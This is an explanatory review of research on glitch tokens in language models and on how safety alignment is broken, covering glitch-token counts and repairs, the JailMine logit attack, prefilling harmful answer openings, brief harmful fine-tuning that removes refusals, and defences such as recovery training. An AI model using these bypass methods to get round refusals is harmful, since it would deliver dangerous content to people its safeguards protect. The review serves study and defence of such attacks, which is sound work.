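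The limit of 2,000 tests puts GlitchHunter at a disadvantage, because its first random sample alone is about 1,600 tokens for Llama 2 and 6,400 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. If Wu and colleagues counted only GlitchHunter's first 2,000 tests, they mostly measured random sampling. They left out GlitchProber because it needs labelled examples, but its initial sample would also have exceeded the limit on every model.

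### Five counts for one model

Wu and colleagues also object to identifying glitch tokens with a single prompt, since small changes in wording can change the result. They count a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts. The published figures for Llama-2-7b-chat support their objection.

| Researchers | Test | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A plain request to repeat the token | 6,425 |
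| Fan and colleagues | A similar request that supplies the start of the answer | 4,743 |
| Li and colleagues | Repetition, spelling and length, with worked examples | About 2,300 |
| Wu and colleagues | Failure with three repetition prompts | At least 532 |
| Land and Bartolo | Very low probability with every prompt, among 639 suspects | 20 |

The last two counts are incomplete because those researchers tested only part of the vocabulary. The first three cover nearly all of it. A token that fails repetition also fails the three-task test, so with the same prompts the three-task list would have to be at least as long as the repetition list. But it is only about a third as long, so at least 4,100 of the tokens that failed for Zhang and colleagues must have passed all three tasks in the 2024 study.

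The prompts are the most likely reason the counts differ. Zhang and colleagues used a prompt beginning "Can you repeat the token" and gave no examples. Fan and colleagues added the words "Here is the repeated string:", and the count fell by about 1,700. They had also removed 229 entries that can't occur in normal text or have special functions, but that explains only a small part of the drop. Li and colleagues supplied worked examples and the start of an answer. Differences in how strictly each group marked the answers may also have contributed.

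So the model can read most of the 6,425 tokens and fails on them only when the request gives it little help. This is still a weakness, but a milder one than in tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp". The plain repetition test does seem better than the 2024 test at avoiding ordinary words. Removing common English words from a random half of Llama 2's vocabulary eliminated about 9% of the glitch tokens on Zhang and colleagues' list, compared with about a third of those in the 2024 study, though the two groups may have used different word lists.

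### Other repairs

GlitchCleaner changes the same parts of the model as GlitchProber but learns the correction from examples. Fan and colleagues add two small matrices, A and B, beside each large weight matrix W in the MLP gate and data:

W′ = W + λAB

The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. Training changes only A and B, which add less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88%, against 50.08% for GlitchProber. However, they took GlitchProber's percentages from its own paper and applied them to their new lists. They also trained and tested GlitchCleaner on the same tokens and prompts, so the comparison favours their method.

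They describe the repair as lossless because λ should be 0 for normal prompts. The average benchmark scores hardly changed, but Gemma's MMLU score rose from 38.14% to 40.27% and its GSM8K score fell from 10.99% to 9.33%. If λ worked as described, some ordinary benchmark questions must contain tokens on the glitch list.

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues criticise earlier work for finding too few glitch tokens, paying too little attention to safety and offering no effective repair. Their detector, GlitchQuiz, uses more varied prompts, and their repair, GlitchEdit, changes the embeddings of glitch tokens without training. They report that glitch tokens can bypass safety training, and that GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. They disclosed their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

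The same lead authors later compared the repairs on ten models and added GlitchPatch, which works from outside the model. It replaces a glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. In one example, similar to the Nitrome case, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly described an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", a single token, it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues found that deleting the merge rules for glitch tokens did more harm than good, because the tokenizer needs fragments such as "rastructure" to build normal tokens such as "Infrastructure". GlitchPatch therefore leaves the rules alone and replaces a glitch token only where it appears in the final tokenized text.

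| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Accuracy in practical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 67.8% |

The practical tasks, which Tang and colleagues ran on five of the models, were answering questions about named things, copying text exactly and completing names in computer code. GlitchProber improved accuracy on them by less than two percentage points. It repaired only 22.9% of the tokens that failed repetition, so the harder test doesn't explain why its repair rate was half the original figure. GlitchProber's formulas need suitable constants for each model, and the study used mostly newer models, but its large deficit is unlikely to come only from its settings. An independent comparison would be welcome, because Tang and colleagues developed two of the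 four methods.

They also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them, and to 6.1% after GlitchPatch replaced the tokens. The text of the requests was identical both times, so this is good evidence that the tokens themselves weaken refusals. It also suggests that the 96.36% in the earlier paper reflects particularly effective attacks rather than the usual effect of a glitch token in a harmful request.

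### Glitch tokens in current models

Recent open-weight models still fail the three-task test on many tokens. Tang and colleagues counted 29,451 such tokens in Qwen3.8-27B (11.86% of the vocabulary), 20,444 in GLM-4.7-Flash (13.20%) and 36,045 in Gemma-4-31B (13.75%). Missing training data can't fully explain these failures. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version on only 15,878, although the two share a tokenizer and learned from largely the same text. At least 6,148 tokens therefore cause failures only in the smaller model.

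Fan and colleagues used a repetition test and found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the decline to more training data. They also found failures in DeepSeek-V3-0324, a 685-billion-parameter model that answered "saysay" when they asked it to repeat "Azalera".

There is less evidence about the leading closed models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of an endless repetition loop in GPT-6 and strange text from Claude Opus 5. Individual reports don't show how common such failures are, and a model can also get stuck in a loop for reasons other than glitch tokens.

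Some researchers try to prevent glitch tokens when they build the tokenizer. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applies Land and Bartolo's tool to three programming models. In one of them, StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. Many of these probably entered the vocabulary because a few large software projects repeat them often, so limiting the influence of such projects should keep many of them out. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokenizer that fills the last 10% of its vocabulary with multi-word sequences instead of more word fragments. In a small Llama model, this left far fewer tokens with embeddings close to those of unused entries.

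## What does "Lockpicking LLMs" show about safety training?

Tang and colleagues found that inserting glitch tokens into a harmful request can weaken a model's refusal. For "Lockpicking LLMs", Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded how five open-weight models refuse harmful requests, then tried to break those refusals. Their attack, JailMine, acts on the model's output scores rather than on the user's prompt. Its average success rates on two benchmarks were 96% and 94%. They have since revised the preprint and retitled it *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment*.

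### Stock refusals

For the refusal study, the researchers took 100 harmful questions from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, and collected ten replies to each question from every model. They used an automatic classifier to identify harmful replies. When they simply asked the questions, the models gave harmful answers 6.38% of the time on average.

| Model | Harmful answers | Most common type of refusal |
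|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0% | Identification (45.00%) |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0% | Identification (76.50%) |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 1.8% | Incapacity (43.40%) |
| Gemma-7b-it | 9.6% | Incapacity (92.16%) |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 20.5% | Incapacity (91.04%) |

Li and colleagues sorted the refusals by their first ten tokens. Four stock patterns covered 99.19% of them. Incapacity ("I cannot") made up 54.24% on average and identification ("As a responsible AI") 33.48%. Apologies accounted for 9.48%, and remarks such as "It is important to note that" for 1.99%. The four patterns comprise only 17 opening phrases.

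### Less likely, but still possible

The researchers also added the start of a cooperative answer to the end of each question. The average rate of harmful answers rose to 25%, and to 31.37% when the added text was longer and more specific. Llama 3's rate rose from 1.8% to 41.55%, while neither Llama 2 model exceeded 10.85%. Li and colleagues infer that safety training lowers the logits of agreeable openings and teaches the model some refusal phrases, but leaves harmful answers among its candidate outputs.

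Part of this is true of any language model. The formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so no answer ever disappears completely. The more interesting claim is about what happens after the opening. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose safety training cuts the probability of an agreeable opening from 50% to 0.1%, but a harmful answer still follows that opening 90% of the time. Ordinary users will get the harmful answer in about 9 of every 10,000 requests, but someone who can force the opening will get it in 9 of every 10.

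The refusal study fits this account but can't confirm it. Li and colleagues didn't test the same models before safety training, so they couldn't see which parts of an answer the training had changed.

### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues did make that comparison in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and call this shallow safety alignment. They also found stock refusals, with Llama-2-7b-chat beginning "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. In Li and colleagues' study, 45% of the same model's refusals began by identifying it as an AI. The most common opening evidently depends on the set-up, but both studies found a narrow range of openings.

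Their first experiment used base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin its answers with a refusal.

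To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave base and safety-trained models the same harmful answers to read. At each position they measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p is the safety-trained model's probability for a token v, and q is the base model's. If p and q are equal for every token, D is 0. If there are only two possible tokens, and safety training raises the probability of one from 10% to 90%, D is about 1.76. The differences were much larger at the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

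When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7b-chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Li and colleagues report a much lower rate of 8.95% for the same model, probably in part because they added their text to the question rather than to the model's own answer. Further training raised the rate of harmful responses even more, from 1.5% to 87.9% after six steps on 100 harmful examples, and it changed the model's predictions most at the first tokens.

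Qi and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the training stays shallow. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts with harmful instructions and then refuses. In the later stage, when a second model scores the answers, the model being trained soon learns to refuse from the first word. It then almost never produces a bad start, so the training can't correct what would follow one. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers link the problem to language models' more general tendency to stay consistent with the text so far, which they expect to cause weaknesses beyond attacks on the opening words.

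### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues propose training on the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse at once, as usual. The rest of the time, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there. The resulting text is incoherent because it breaks off in the middle of the instructions to say "I cannot fulfill your request", but it teaches the model to recover from a bad start. They also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities.

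| Attack on Llama-2-7b-chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the prompt (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings (the 330 requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Safety training only slightly reduced the model's performance on ordinary requests, where its win rate against Text-Davinci-003 fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. These are good results for so few examples, although roughly one in five of the optimised prompts still worked.

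A second remedy protects the model during later training by penalising changes to the first five tokens of its answers. With this penalty, training on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Companies that let customers train models on company servers could use this method. It can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it without the penalty.

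### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested recovery training with much longer openings than Qi and colleagues had used. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma 2 model with this training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time, so the training still helped, but far less than near the start of an answer. The effect was also fragile, since fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

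Their own defence leaves the model's parameters alone. At intervals during an answer, it inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal values at that point. With 500-token openings, it stopped at least 99.7% of harmful answers from Gemma 2. It still worked after the model was further trained on harmless instructions. This complicates the view that safety training is shallow, because the model's internal values still differ between harmful and harmless text hundreds of tokens into an answer, even though the model doesn't act on the difference.

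Other researchers have changed the training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed harmful text at each position. Total suppression was about three times that of a standard method, and suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as strong. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a different training method, which reduced the success rate of attacks on the start of the answer from 49.6% to 21.7% on average across five models, but the attacks still succeeded against Llama 3 8B at least 83.5% of the time.

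Researchers have made progress, but no method works for every model. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers move part of safety training into the model's initial training, and write that genuinely deep alignment "remains an open challenge".

All of these defences also depend on who is running the model. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with their own copy can switch off the checks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages, and in its tests the protection weakened when more of a harmful reply was already in place.

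### What the attacker needs

JailMine requires control of the model's output scores. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this control, but an ordinary user of a closed chatbot doesn't. Li and colleagues say their attack doesn't apply to closed models such as GPT-4, and they leave it to future work to study whether the attack could transfer to them.

Someone with that much control has other options, including the six steps of harmful training that undid Llama 2's refusals. JailMine therefore adds little to what a capable attacker could already do to these five models. The revised paper describes another danger, that an attacker could alter an open-weight model and republish it as an improvement, and developers could unknowingly build on it. The experiments don't test whether developers would notice the changes.

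The first version of the paper tested no defences. The revision tests three and reports average attack success rates between 67% and 77% against them, compared with 95.65% without a defence. Two of the three work by changing the prompt, so they aren't well matched to an attack on the output scores. The revision doesn't test recovery training, the most relevant defence.

The models tested in "Lockpicking LLMs" are also old. In a broader study of newer models, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models and found all of them vulnerable when an attacker controls the start of the answer, though some recent models resisted better.

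### How reliable was the judge?

The success rates depend on automatic classifiers. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The revised paper names its successor, Llama Guard 3, but still cites version 2. They say the classifier detects nearly 100% of toxic content. Chao and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 with three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. It agreed with the experts' majority verdict 87.7% of the time, missed 10.9% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the harmless ones.

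The classifier evidently recognises flat refusals, since it labelled none of Llama 2's answers harmful when the researchers asked the questions plainly. Errors are more likely when a model seems to agree but says nothing useful. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, automatic judges often make mistakes because they rely on surface cues such as "sure" or "here is a tutorial".

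The revised paper includes a harmless answer among its examples of harmful content. Asked for guidance on physically harming other people, Llama-2-7b-chat agrees to help and then explains how to do a barrel roll and a backflip. Li and colleagues used a second classifier to check that answers were relevant to the request, which should remove some false positives. But they counted a question as a success as soon as one answer passed, so repeated attempts made a false positive more likely. With a 13.2% error rate and five independent attempts at a question, the first classifier would pass at least one harmless answer about half the time.

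The true success rate is probably lower than 96%, but nobody can say by how much without human ratings of the answers. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because Qi and colleagues reached it with different requests and a different judge.

### Would more varied refusals help?

Li and colleagues argue that publishing the weakness shows developers why they need stronger checks and defences. They also say they follow ethical guidelines to keep their techniques from being used to harm existing models. But even if developers fix the weakness in new models, already downloaded copies of open-weight models will still have it.

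Li and colleagues suggest that developers could teach models a wider range of refusals, which would make it harder for an attacker to rely on recognising stock phrases. They think their attack could still work with more computing power, though the amount needed might be unacceptable.

Against this kind of attacker, more varied refusals would mostly hide the weakness. New phrases change how a refusal begins, but they don't make a harmful continuation any less likely once the answer has started badly. In the formula above, they affect only the first factor, while recovery training works on the second.

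There is some evidence that variety helps against a different attack, which removes refusals by deleting a single pattern from the model's internal values. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in a small model with about 1 billion parameters. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, each example pushes the model in much the same direction, and one deletion can undo most of the effect. Labunets measures the variety of the openings by their stable rank:

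stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

The value is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, and 4 if four first tokens are equally common. More varied openings made the refusals harder to remove. Only variety in the first token helps, though, and 11 of the 17 stock phrases that Li and colleagues list begin with "I". Adding dozens more that begin with "I" would help a developer very little.

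Developers could also drop the stock phrases. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on answers that explain why a request is dangerous without a sentence such as "I can't help with that". Llama 3.1 8B then answered 65% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 40% when the training answers included the stock sentence. Its average rate of harmful answers on four jailbreak benchmarks hardly changed, at 20% without the stock sentence and 21% with it.

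Training a model to keep to a safe role looks more promising than training it to use particular refusal phrases. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that, for most of the models tested, forcing the model to begin its answer agreeably increased harmful answers much less after this training than after standard safety training.
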